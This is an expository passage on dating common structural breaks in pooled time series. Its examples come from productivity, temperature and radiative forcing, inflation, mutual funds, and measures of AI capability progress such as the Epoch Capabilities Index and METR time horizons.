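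The delay between a cause and its effect on the data can be much longer. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses a model of the US economy in which households and firms may not notice that productivity growth has changed. Although consumption and output per person would both be about 45% higher without the slowdown, the behavior of households and firms suggests that they did not take it into account for up to three decades. According to the paper, their beliefs most likely changed in 2008, though the early 2000s are also plausible.

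Because of this delay, output, consumption and investment responded less at first than they would have if people had noticed the slowdown immediately, and much of the adjustment came later. Bai and colleagues pooled these same three series for the United States, so a precise common break in them could date the adjustment rather than the slowdown. The length of the delay is also uncertain, since it comes from a model rather than direct observation.

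Pooling can't correct for a delay that all the series share. Suppose an event in period 50 shifts the means of ten series eight periods later, each by δ equal to σ. A single series would typically give an estimate near period 58, with a 95% interval from about 47 to 69, which is wide enough to include the date of the event. Pooling all ten narrows the interval to about 57 to 59. That is a good estimate of when the series changed, but an analyst who reads it as the date of the event will be wrong, and adding more series will narrow the interval further without moving it closer to period 50.

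### Two bends in the temperature record

Kim and colleagues applied their method for joined trends to annual data from 1900 to 2014 on temperature and a possible cause of its changes, radiative forcing. Radiative forcing measures how much greenhouse gases, sunlight, particles in the air and other factors alter the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. One forcing series covered only long-lived greenhouse gases, and the other added most of the remaining factors. The 11 temperature series were four for the globe, two for each hemisphere, and an average for each of these three regions.

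Earlier research had suggested that warming sped up in the early 1960s and slowed in the 1990s. Kim and colleagues dated each change in a separate part of the record, using both the original temperatures and temperatures filtered to remove the estimated effects of two natural climate cycles in the Atlantic. The table gives the dates they found by fitting each series separately.

| Series | First bend (1900–1992 data) | Second bend (1963–2014 data) |
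|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse-gas forcing | 1963 | 1992 |
| Total forcing | 1966 | 1990 |
| 11 temperature series, unfiltered | 1939 to 1985 | 1966 to 2005 |
| 11 temperature series, filtered | 1956 to 1966 | 1984 to 2007 (eight in 1991 or 1992) |

A date estimated from a single noisy series can be unreliable. Without filtering, the estimated date of the first bend was 1941 in one global temperature data set and 1985 in another. Filtering brought the dates much closer together. The exact filter made little difference, since choosing it separately for each series moved the dates by at most two years.

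Kim and colleagues then paired each temperature series with a forcing series and estimated a common date. For the first bend in the unfiltered data, the common date was always within about a year of the date estimated from the forcing series alone, even when the temperature series alone gave a date 20 years away. The forcing series has so little noise that it supplies nearly all the dating information. The common date is therefore in effect the date of the bend in forcing, and its precision is not evidence that temperatures changed course at the same time.

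Kim and colleagues used the bootstrap described earlier to test whether the separate dates differed by more than chance would explain. For most pairs, they did not reject a common date. But for unfiltered temperatures this is weak evidence that the dates match, because the noise is so large that even a gap of decades could be due to chance. Their larger test, of whether forcing and the global, northern and southern temperatures all share a date, shows the problem. The table gives its results for the first bend, which they date to 1963 in greenhouse-gas forcing. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if all four series changed together.

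| Data set | Unfiltered dates (global, north, south) | p-value | Filtered dates (global, north, south) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 1985, 1985, 1976 | 0.22 | 1965, 1966, 1956 | 0.10 |
| NASA | 1976, 1939, 1966 | 0.58 | 1960, 1965, 1960 | below 0.01 |
| Average | 1985, 1985, 1975 | 0.10 | 1960, 1965, 1956 | below 0.01 |

In the NASA data, the test does not reject a common date when the temperature dates are up to 37 years apart. It does reject one for the filtered series, whose dates are all within three years of 1963, because those series have less noise and the test can detect smaller differences. The rejections may be somewhat exaggerated, because global temperature is close to an average of the two hemispheres, so the three series are far from independent. Still, the results with total forcing follow the same pattern.

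Kim and colleagues conclude that forcing and filtered temperatures bend at common dates, and much of their evidence supports this. When they tested both bends together in pairs of series from 1926 to 2014, they did not reject common dates for any filtered temperature series. The larger test also did not reject a common date for the second bend in any filtered data set. For the first bend, however, two of the three data sets provide evidence against a common date.

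The second bend is less certain to have happened. Many climate scientists attribute the apparent slowdown in warming to natural variability. With filtered data, Kim and colleagues found a significant first bend in all 11 temperature series at the 5% level. They found a significant second bend in six series at that level, and in seven or eight at the 10% level, depending on the forcing series. None of these was a northern series, so the second-bend dates estimated for the northern series may belong to a change that didn't occur.

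Kim and colleagues argue that a shared bend is better evidence of a causal link than a shared trend, since any two series that rise steadily will appear related. But seven of the 11 filtered temperature series bend three to seven years before greenhouse-gas forcing does, and an effect can't precede its cause. Either those temperature dates are several years too early, which is quite possible with such noisy data, or something else changed the trend first. The case that greenhouse gases warm the planet rests mainly on physics, and break dates this uncertain can add only a little to it.

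## What does the pooled date mean if the series did not break together?

In the temperature record, some series may not have changed at all, and others may have changed in different years. A series without a break reduces precision only slightly in a long record and does not bias the pooled date. Series with different break dates can shift the pooled date to a period when none of them changed, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for this.

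### When some series do not break

A series without a break adds nothing to D, and its error curve has no true minimum that could pull the estimate towards it. Bai's condition for finding the exact date allows some series not to change. So does the equivalent condition in *Panel Data Models with Time-Varying Latent Group Structures* (2023), which studies regressions in which the coefficients of groups of series change.

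In a short record, an unbroken series does add noise, because the analyst has to estimate its means. Suppose the break is in the middle of the record and σ is 1. When the analyst compares the true date with the period before it, each unbroken series adds a variance of 16/(T + 2) to the difference in squared error. That is 1.3 in a record of 10 periods but only 0.16 in a record of 100. The table shows the effect of adding twenty unbroken series to five that jump by σ.

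| Length of record | Neighbour fits better, five series | Neighbour fits better, with twenty unbroken series added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 19% | 28% |
| 100 periods | 14% | 16% |

### When the dates differ

If the series break at different dates, any single date is wrong for some of them. The pooled estimate is the date with the smallest total loss across the series, so it depends on how quickly each series' loss grows as the date moves further from that series' own break.

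For a level shift, misdating a series by ℓ periods adds about ℓδ² to its squared error. If kᵢ is the true date of series i, the total cost of a pooled date k is therefore about

Σ (δᵢ²/σᵢ²) × |k − kᵢ|.

The weighted median of the true dates minimises this sum. It is the date with half the dating information on either side.

For a bend, a date that is ℓ periods off shifts the whole line after the bend by δℓ, as the algebra in Kim and colleagues' appendix shows. Refitting the lines absorbs part of this error, but the remaining cost still grows with ℓ². Using the variance formula for a bend, the total cost is about

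(nL(1 − L)/4) × Σ (δᵢ²/σᵢ²) × (k − kᵢ)².

The weighted mean of the true dates minimises this sum. In both cases, each series' weight is its dating information, which is why the forcing series set the common date in the temperature study.

Bai remarks that if each series has its own break date, the common-break estimator can be seen as estimating the mean of those dates. This is roughly true for bends in a trend, but for level shifts, the subject of his paper, the estimate is closer to the median. The estimate and the mean match if the dates are scattered symmetrically and the information in a series is unrelated to its date. But if nine equally informative series jump at period 50 and a tenth jumps at period 90, the mean is 54 and the pooled date is 50.

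Both results are approximations that work when the break dates are close together relative to the length of the record. When the dates are far apart, the fit to a series worsens more slowly with the dating error than the formulas imply. For example, if three series have equal bends at periods 40, 50 and 70 of a 100-period record, the mean date is 53, but the single date that fits best without noise is 49.

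For level shifts, the expressions in Bai's proof give the exact expected increase in a series' sum of squared residuals when the date k misses the true date k0 by ℓ periods. The increase is ℓδ² multiplied by k0/k if k is too late, or by (T − k0)/(T − k) if it is too early. Summed across the series, this increase has no minimum strictly between two neighbouring true dates, so without noise the pooled date always coincides with one of the true dates.

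Jiang and Kurozumi (2021), in *A new test for common breaks in heterogeneous panel data models*, study two groups of series that break at different dates, where the gap between the dates is a fixed share of the record's length. They prove that in a large panel the pooled date almost certainly lies between the two dates or within a limited number of periods of one of them.

### Three series with three dates

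Suppose three independent series of 400 periods break at periods 190, 196 and 214. The median break date is 196 and the mean is 200. In one version each series jumps by σ, and in the other each slope changes by 0.1σ per period. The table shows the pooled date for each version without noise in the estimate, with intervals from the standard formulas.

| | Level shifts | Slope changes |
|---|---|---|
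| Pooled date | 196 | 199.7 |
| Nominal 95% interval | 192.3 to 199.7 | 197.4 to 202.0 |
| True dates inside the interval | 196 | None |

For the slope changes, the interval excludes every true date. Noise would move the estimate in other samples, but in about four out of five the interval would still contain none of the true dates. The interval is roughly correct for the weighted mean of the dates, a time when no series changed.

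For the level shifts, the interval in the table contains one true date, but noise can easily move the pooled date away from it. Just after the middle date, moving the pooled date later worsens the fit for two series and improves it for the third. The improvement cancels the worsening in one of the other two, so the total misfit rises only as fast as it would for a single series, while all three series still contribute noise.

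If each series has dating information d, the pooled estimate therefore has information of only d²/(3d), or d/3, about the middle date, which is less than the middle series has alone. The analyst, who assumes a common break, uses 3d, so the reported interval is a ninth of the correct width if the dates are far enough apart that the other two don't limit the error. A nominal 95% interval contains the middle date only about 45% of the time, ignoring rounding, whatever the size of the jumps.

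The estimate is even less certain when the series split evenly between two break dates. With only the series that jump at 190 and 214, the two drifts nearly cancel at every date in between, so where the minimum falls depends mostly on noise. The pooled date could be 202, with a 95% interval from 196.5 to 207.5 that excludes both true dates.

### Why adding series makes this worse

Adding more series with the same mix of break dates narrows the interval without moving its centre towards any series' own date. The table continues the example, with equal numbers of series breaking at 190, 196 and 214.

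| Series | Level shifts: nominal 95% interval | Slope changes: nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 196 ± 3.7 | 199.7 ± 2.3 |
| 30 | 196 ± 0.4 | 199.7 ± 0.7 |
| 300 | 196 ± 0.04 | 199.7 ± 0.2 |

For the slope changes, the chance that the interval contains any of the true dates falls towards zero. For the level shifts, the interval may contain one group's date, but it excludes the dates of the other two-thirds of the series.

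For level shifts, the reported interval is too narrow even if the analyst only wants the centre of the dates. If every series has its own date, few break exactly at the median, so the total objective function is rounded near the median instead of V-shaped. The error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of series, while the reported interval shrinks in proportion to the number itself. With 100 series that jump by σ, at dates with a standard deviation of 10 periods, the 95% interval should be about ±3 periods to account for noise alone, but the standard formula gives ±0.1 before rounding.

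### The levels and slopes before and after

A wrong date also distorts the estimates of how each series changed. If the pooled date is later than a series' own break, some observations from after the break enter the estimate for the earlier period. If it is too early, some observations from before the break enter the estimate for the later period. Jiang and Kurozumi's formulas show this for regression coefficients, of which a mean is the simplest case.

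Suppose the mean of a series rises from 4 to 7 after period 40 of a 100-period record, but the pooled date is 50. The estimated mean before the break is 4.6, so the estimated jump is 2.4 instead of 3. If the series had jumped after period 70 instead, the estimated mean after the break would be 5.8, and the estimated jump would be 1.8.

For joined trends, the error affects both estimated slopes because the two lines have to meet. In the table, the true slope rises from 1 to 2 in a record of 100 periods, and the analyst places the bend at period 50.

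| True bend | Estimated slope before | Estimated slope after | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 40 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| Period 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Period 60 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The estimated change is too small whether the pooled date is early or late. If the slopes are growth rates, a forecast based on the last row would also be too low. Adding more series at the same dates doesn't correct these errors, but it can shrink the standard errors of coefficients that the series share.

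Okui and Wang (2018), in *Heterogeneous structural breaks in panel data models*, used simulations to measure the error from pooling series that did not break together. Their panels had three groups of series. The coefficient changed at one-half and five-sixths of the record in the first group, at one-third and five-sixths in the second, and never in the third, which had 40% of the series.

They compared three methods on these panels. Their own method sorts the series into groups and dates each group's breaks separately. The methods of Baltagi and colleagues and of Qian and Su assume that all the series share the same break dates, and Qian and Su's also assumes that they share the same coefficients. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the coefficients, with 40 periods and the smaller of two noise levels.

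| Method | 50 series | 100 series |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dates for each group | 95% | 94% |
| Common dates, separate coefficients | 71% | 71% |
| Common dates and coefficients | 4% | 1% |

The third method does so badly partly because the groups have different coefficients, so the second method is a fairer guide to the effect of wrong dates. Okui and Wang also gave the second method the number of distinct break dates in the panel, which an analyst would rarely know.

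### One break or several?

An analyst who allows for several common breaks may find each group's break date and report it as a break in every series. Okui and Wang's panels have three distinct break dates, but no series breaks more than twice and many never break. A method that assumes common breaks could find all three dates correctly and still assign too many breaks to every series.

More data makes this outcome more likely. In the example with thirty series that jump at 190, 196 or 214, a single date at 196 leaves 222σ² of squared error beyond the noise. Allowing a second common break at 214 removes 164σ² of that error. If there were no second break, an extra date chosen in advance would reduce the squared error by only about 30σ², by fitting the noise. The break at 214 is therefore easy to detect, and with enough series the one at 190 will be too. There will then appear to be three common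 breaks, although each happened in only a third of the series.

Separate coefficients for each series make the mistake easier to notice, because twenty of the thirty estimated jumps at each date will be close to zero. A method with shared coefficients shows only the average jump, so if all the jumps have the same size and direction, the panel appears to have three breaks, each a third of the true size. Smaller breaks are harder to detect, so the method may miss some. With 40 periods, Qian and Su's method found the correct number of distinct dates in only 20% of Okui and Wang's panels of 50 series and 22% of those with 100. The method that dated each group separately found the correct number for each group at least 99% of the time.

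### When a wrong date is still useful

A pooled date can be a good summary of breaks that happened close together, even if it isn't the exact date of any of them. For instance, if several AI companies sped up within two months of one another, the pooled date could still show which half of the year they sped up in.

The pooled date can be closer to a series' own break than an estimate from that series alone if the true dates are close together. Suppose four series have equally clear bends, and each alone would date its bend with a standard error of 12 months. Pooling reduces the standard error to 6 months. If the true dates have a standard deviation of 3 months, the pooled date typically misses a given series' break by 6.5 months, still far better than 12. If that standard deviation is 24 months, the typical miss is about 22 months, and separate estimates are better.

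If the bends are equally informative, pooling and dating each series separately are equally accurate when the standard deviation of the true dates equals the standard error of a date estimated from a single series. The number of series doesn't change this. Pooling therefore has the greatest advantage when the series are noisy and their dates are similar, and it becomes the less accurate method as the series get clearer or their dates get further apart.

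An analyst who uses the pooled date in this way should widen the interval to allow for the spread of the true dates. In the example with a standard deviation of 3 months, the 95% interval for one series' date grows only from ±11.8 to ±12.8 months. With a standard deviation of 24 months, it grows to ±42 months. Even a suitably wide interval can't show which series changed first, so a pooled date doesn't help determine whether one change caused another.

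## How can the shared-date assumption be tested or relaxed?

Under the shared-date assumption, every series that breaks does so at the same date. If this is true, giving each series its own break date improves the fit only by chance, so a larger improvement than chance would explain is evidence against the assumption. Tests based on this comparison often miss large differences between dates when the records are short. An analyst can also relax the assumption by letting the dates differ and estimating how far apart they are.

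### Comparing one date with several

Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, developed what they believed was the first such test for systems of regressions:

1. Fit the system with one break date for all the series, and keep the date with the highest quasi-likelihood.
2. Fit it again with a separate date for each series.
3. Take the difference between the logarithms of the two quasi-likelihoods and double it.

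For independent series with known noise variances, the statistic is the increase in squared error from using one date instead of separate dates, with each series' error divided by its noise variance. In the invented series A and B, where σ is about 1, the total is 15.2 with one date and 6.0 + 4.8 = 10.8 with separate dates, so the statistic is 4.4. The two series share a break date, so this increase is entirely due to noise.

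The critical value must allow for such chance gains, and it depends on the sizes of the jumps and on the noise. The analyst therefore simulates random walks that match the estimated jumps and noise, and records how much separate dates improve the fit in each simulation. The critical value for a 5% test is the level that 5% of these improvements exceed. Trying every combination of dates in every simulation is slow, so Oka and Perron also offer a faster search that approximates the best combination.

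The table gives the method's rejection rates at the 5% level for pairs of series with 100 periods each and noise that is independent over time.

| Jump in each series | Both break at period 35 | Breaks at periods 35 and 50 | Breaks at 35 and 50, noise correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 1.0σ | 5% | 55% | 73% |
| 1.5σ | 1% | 93% | 98% |

When the jumps were half the noise standard deviation, the test almost never detected that the breaks were 15 periods apart. Fitting any single date between the two breaks puts a total of 15 periods on the wrong side of the fitted break, which raises the statistic by at most about 15δ²/σ², or 3.75 for these jumps. Noise alone contributed more than that in the example with series A and B.

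Noise that was correlated across the two series made the test more powerful, probably because only one series has jumped in the periods between the breaks, so the other acts as a control. Persistent noise made the test less reliable. When 80% of each period's deviation carried over to the next and the jumps were small, the test often had about a 10% chance of rejecting a true shared date.

Oka and Perron applied the test to US inflation in durable goods, nondurable goods and services from 1984 to 2002. Clark had earlier assumed that each series' mean shifted in the same quarter. The pooled estimate of the break date was the first quarter of 1992, but the test rejected a shared date, with a statistic of 9.0 against a critical value of 5.2. It did not reject a shared date for nondurable goods and services alone (0.7 against 2.5).

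Estimating a separate break date for durables moved their break to the first quarter of 1995, with a 95% interval from mid-1994 to the end of 1995. The interval for the other two series ended in the third quarter of 1992. The wrong date had also distorted the estimate of persistence in durables, which measures how strongly inflation depends on its own past values. Persistence was 0.81 with the shared date and 0.32 with the separate one.

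### Testing whether bends coincide

The theory behind that test does not cover trend lines that bend without jumping. Kim and colleagues developed tests for this case, including one that uses only the dates estimated from each series separately. Because the estimated date of a bend is approximately normally distributed, the calculation is simple when the series are independent. The analyst subtracts the weighted mean date from each estimated date, divides each difference by that date's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the N series share a date, the total follows a chi-square distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom.

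In their simulations, which used very sharp bends, the tests nearly always rejected hypotheses that were wrong by 5% of the record. With a slope change of 0.1σ in the middle of 100 periods, two bends must be about 11 periods apart before the test has a 50% chance of rejecting a shared date. In a record of 30 periods with a slope change of 0.2σ, they must be about 10 periods apart, a third of the record. Failure to reject in a short record is therefore weak evidence that the dates are the same.

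### A test for large panels

Jiang and Kurozumi designed a test for panels with too many series to estimate as a system of regressions. They estimate one date by pooled least squares and fit each series separately before and after it. They then add up the residuals of all the series from the start of the record to each period. As in Elliott and Müller's method, large running totals are evidence against the date.

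The test statistic is the largest squared total relative to a measure of the noise. That measure comes from a second fit, which allows an extra break on each side of the pooled date. Without the extra breaks, a wrong pooled date would inflate the measure, and the test could become less likely to reject as the jumps grew.

The theory assumes that the noise is independent across series and that the number of periods is large relative to the number of series. In the simulations below, the coefficients changed by 0 to 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, half the series broke a quarter of the way through the record and the rest three-quarters of the way through.

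| Periods | Series | Rejections when the date is shared | Rejections when there are two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 50 | 7% | 46% |
| 50 | 10 | 5% | 17% |
| 50 | 50 | 4% | 85% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 43% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% | 98% |

With 10 series and 20 periods, the test rejected a shared date equally often whether or not the series had one. It also tends to miss a small group of exceptions. With 50 series, 50 periods and moderately persistent noise, it rejected a shared date 95% of the time when half the series broke 20 periods after the others, but only 11% of the time when two series differed from the rest.

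The test adds the residuals of different series before squaring them, so upward and downward jumps can cancel. It is therefore likely to have less power when the series jump in both directions. The simulations do not show this further weakness because the coefficients rose at the break in every simulated series.

A rejection doesn't prove that the dates differ, because the test also rejects when all the series have the same two breaks. Jiang and Kurozumi ran into this problem with US mutual fund returns from 2005 to 2011. The test rejected a single common break in nine of ten fund categories, but a separate search found several breaks at similar times in different categories. For returns from June 2008 onwards, the test did not reject at the 5% level in any category, and the estimated break was December 2008 in all ten. This agreement across categories is more convincing than the individual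 tests, since two categories had only 7 and 11 funds and this later period was only 43 months long.

### Sorting series into groups

If the series don't all share a date, groups of them still may, and an analyst who already knows the groups can date each one separately. For a short panel in which the series have the same coefficients, Boldea and Hall describe a simple method of estimating the coefficients in every period and testing whether neighbouring periods differ, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. They warn against using it in longer panels, where so many preliminary tests would bias the results.

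Okui and Wang estimate the groups from the data. Their method starts with a provisional grouping and uses the fused lasso to estimate each group's coefficients and break dates. It then moves each series to the group whose coefficients fit it best, and repeats both steps until no series moves, usually after two or three rounds. They choose the number of groups with an information criterion, which gave the correct number at least 86% of the time in simulations with three groups.

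The previous section's comparison of the grouping method with two methods that impose common dates also measured errors in the estimated dates. With 50 series, 40 periods and the lower noise level, these errors were more than 90 times as large for the common-date methods as for the grouping method. The coefficients ranged from 1 to 5, and their typical error was 0.04 with grouping, 0.7 with common dates but separate coefficients, and 1.4 when both dates and coefficients were common.

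Small groups are much harder to date. In a more difficult design, Okui and Wang divided 50 series into one group of 40 and two groups of five. The method found the correct number of breaks in the large group in 88% to 98% of samples, depending on record length, but in only 28% to 35% for the small group with two breaks. A panel of only five series is therefore too small for this approach.

The groups may also be hard to interpret. In data on income and democracy in 90 countries, the method found three groups with breaks and one without. The group without breaks included Switzerland, the United States, China and Iran, because all four had very persistent political systems. Countries in the same group had similar coefficients but not necessarily similar levels of democracy or similar histories.

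*Panel Data Models with Time-Varying Latent Group Structures* allows the groups to change at the break, so that series that behaved alike before it can behave differently afterwards. The method first estimates the break date, then sorts the series into groups separately for the periods before and after it. Using house prices for 377 US metropolitan areas from 1975 to 2014, the paper reports both a break and changes in group membership. However, the method still assumes that all the series share one break date.

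### Partial pooling

In papers from 1992 and 1993, Joseph and Wolfson let each series have its own break date, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst estimates. In a Bayesian hierarchical version, the analyst also sets priors for the average and spread of the dates, then uses all the series to update both, along with each series' own date. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each series' estimated date depends partly on the other series but can differ from theirs.

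Suppose five independent series bend, and estimating each one's date separately gives months 24, 28, 31, 36 and 46, each with a standard error of 6 months. These estimates have a mean of 33 and a variance of 72. Noise accounts for 6² = 36 of that variance, leaving 36 for real differences between the dates. The estimated standard deviation of the true dates is therefore 6 months.

If the spread is τ and each date has a standard error of s, the variance of the average of N dates is

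(τ² + s²)/N.

If all the series share one break date, τ is zero and the variance is s²/N. Longer or less noisy records reduce s but not τ, so they can't bring the standard error below τ/√N. Only adding more series can lower that limit. The table gives 95% intervals for the average date, assuming the analyst knows the spread.

| Standard error of each date | 5 series, one shared date | 5 series, spread of 6 months | 20 series, spread of 6 months |
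|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | ±10.5 months | ±11.8 months | ±5.9 months |
| 6 | ±5.3 | ±7.4 | ±3.7 |
| 3 | ±2.6 | ±5.9 | ±2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | ±5.3 | ±2.6 |

The more precise each date is, the more the spread contributes to the interval's width, from very little to almost all of it.

The floor applies to the average date in the wider population the series represent, such as all companies in an industry. An analyst who only wants the average for these five companies doesn't need to allow for the spread, so ±5.3 months is correct.

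In practice, the spread is also unknown. Allowing for this widens the interval for the population average from ±7.4 to ±10.5 months, twice the width under a shared date. Five series are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and a 95% interval for it runs from 0 to about 24 months. The result of a Bayesian model will therefore depend heavily on the prior for the spread, so the analyst should try several priors.

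Partial pooling also improves the estimate for each series. When the spread equals the standard error, the best estimate is halfway between the series' own date and the mean, so the latest date moves from month 46 to month 39.5. This estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 months, compared with a typical error of 6 months for either the series' own date or the pooled date alone.

These calculations assume that the noise is independent across series. Shared noise moves the estimated dates in the same direction if the slopes change in the same direction, so the estimates can agree even if the true dates differ. If the errors in the five dates had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated spread would rise from 6 to 7.3 months, and the standard error of the average would rise from 3.8 to 5.7 months.

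For level shifts, the analyst should give the hierarchical model each series' whole error curve instead of a single date and standard error, so that the model accounts for dates that fit nearly as well as the best one. In series A, with σ equal to 1, the likelihood of period 5 is 37% of the likelihood of period 4.

### A procedure for a small panel

An analyst with only a few series can combine these methods. The numbers below continue the example with five bends.

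1. **Date each series alone.** First test whether the series broke at all.
2. **Compare the intervals.** The 95% interval for the earliest date runs from month 12 to month 36, and the interval for the latest from month 34 to month 58. They overlap, but this doesn't show that the dates are the same. The gap of 22 months is 2.6 times its standard error, which would be significant if the analyst had chosen these two series in advance.
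3. **Test all the dates together.** The chi-square statistic is 8.0, below the 5% critical value of 9.5, so the test does not reject a shared date. But if the true spread were 6 months, the test would reject only about 32% of the time.
4. **Drop one series at a time.** Without the latest series, the pooled date moves from month 33 to just before month 30. The other four dates vary less than their standard errors would predict, so the estimate of the spread falls to zero. The analyst should check whether something about the latest series, such as how it was measured, explains its date. Dropping each series also shows whether one of them dominates the result, as radiative forcing did in the temperature study, and the analyst can apply Bai's Chow test to the omitted series.
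5. **Report the pooled and partially pooled results together.** For the five bends, these are:

| Estimate | Date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One shared date, all five series | Month 33 | ±5.3 months |
| One shared date, without the latest series | Month 29.8 | ±5.9 months |
| Population average, dates allowed to differ | Month 33 | ±10.5 months |

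## What dates have been estimated for breaks in AI progress, and do they agree?

Published estimates put one speed-up in AI progress in 2024 and a second, at the AI company Anthropic, in late 2025. The 2024 dates range from early in the year to October, but each is uncertain enough that they probably refer to the same change. The later break is less certain because its date and size depend heavily on which models the analyst includes.

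| Series | Break | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), best model from any developer | 8 April 2024 | Estimated, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| ECI, reasoning models compared with earlier types | September 2024 | Release of the first reasoning models |
| Time horizon | October 2024 | Estimated, without an interval |
| Time horizon, informal refit | Early 2024 | Estimated; January 2023 to May 2024 in 90% of reduced samples |
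| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | Start of the faster period in an outside assessment |

### Three kinds of series

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150. Analysts usually track the frontier, the highest score any model has reached so far. The scale has no natural unit, so a break in the ECI is a change in points gained per year.

The second series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks the time horizon of each model, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so analysts fit straight lines to its logarithm, and a break is a change in the doubling time. Individual measurements are imprecise. In the data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with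 an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours.

A change of tasks can also look like a change in progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two versions of the series, and the newer one has more tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the newer version, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This made the rate of progress 22% faster for the same models, an increase more than half the size of the speed-up that Epoch AI found in this series.

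Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing the break date. ErnestScribbler could not test for a more harmful error, which would occur if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Their times would then understate the difficulty of the tasks that only recent models can do, which could create or hide a bend late in the record.

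The third series is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its best-known break came around 2010, much earlier than the others, when growth sped up with the rise of deep learning. Recent changes are hard to date because companies seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten, or about 18 months of growth at that rate. Errors of that size could easily hide a modest change in the growth rate in 2024 or 2025.

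### April or October 2024?

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the frontier from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the index gained 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.85 times with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line scored better than a straight one on both the Akaike criterion (43.6 against 48.8, where lower is better) and the Bayesian criterion (47.0 against 50.4). In 2,000 resampled data sets, it scored better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on the Bayesian. Both criteria count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a search over 5,000 candidate dates, so the evidence for a bend is somewhat weaker than the scores suggest.

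Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break. Three of those six came out within seven weeks around the start of 2022, and only GPT-4 set a new record between March 2022 and February 2024. The early scores are also the noisiest. Epoch AI's 90% range for Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together account for about three-quarters of the bent line's squared error.

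Refitting the same 17 points with the bend at other dates shows how firmly they fix it:

| Date of the bend | Sum of squared errors | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2023 | 215 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 October 2023 | 169 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 April 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| 12 September 2024 | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.85 |
| 17 December 2024 | 181 | 9.6 | 17.8 | 1.85 |
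| No bend | 237 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1 |

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. That date is three weeks after Epoch AI's interval ends, but a bend there fits only slightly worse than one in April, and a likelihood ratio test would not reject it at the 10% level (2.4 against a critical value of 2.7). At the early end, the interval includes March 2023, although a bend there fits hardly better than no bend at all. The bootstrap interval probably extends back that far because the record has so few models from 2023. A resample that omits one or two of them can move the estimated bend by many months.

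Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in the growth of the time horizon, with a break in October 2024. The raw records support a date in the second half of that year. Between November 2023 and June 2024, the record rose from 8.6 to 18.7 minutes, doubling every 6.6 months. Over the next 17 months, it doubled every 4.3 months.

An informal refit of METR's record-setting models put the break around February or March 2024, about seven months earlier than the October 2024 estimate from the same series. The line was then refitted several thousand times, each time without a random 20% of the models. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, 5% fell before 2023, and 5% fell after mid-May 2024. Those figures make October 2024 look very unlikely, but they understate the uncertainty because any two of the reduced samples share most of their models. The data are so sparse that small differences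 in the choice of models can change the estimate. Epoch AI's table, for instance, has no models between May 2020 and March 2023.

### A bend, a jump or a smooth curve

All of these fits assume that the slope of progress changed at one moment, without a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that assumption by comparing eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. The curves were a straight line, a line with one break, five kinds of smooth acceleration, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models.

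Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, followed a single straight line. In WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

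A jump in scores when reasoning models arrived may explain why the estimated ECI break, in April 2024, comes five months before the first of those models. In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, and found gains of 14 points a year for the former and 6 for the latter. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A fit that requires the lines to meet places the break at their crossing, so if scores jumped in September, its date would be several months too early. April 2024 is about where a compromise between a jump and a bend would fall.

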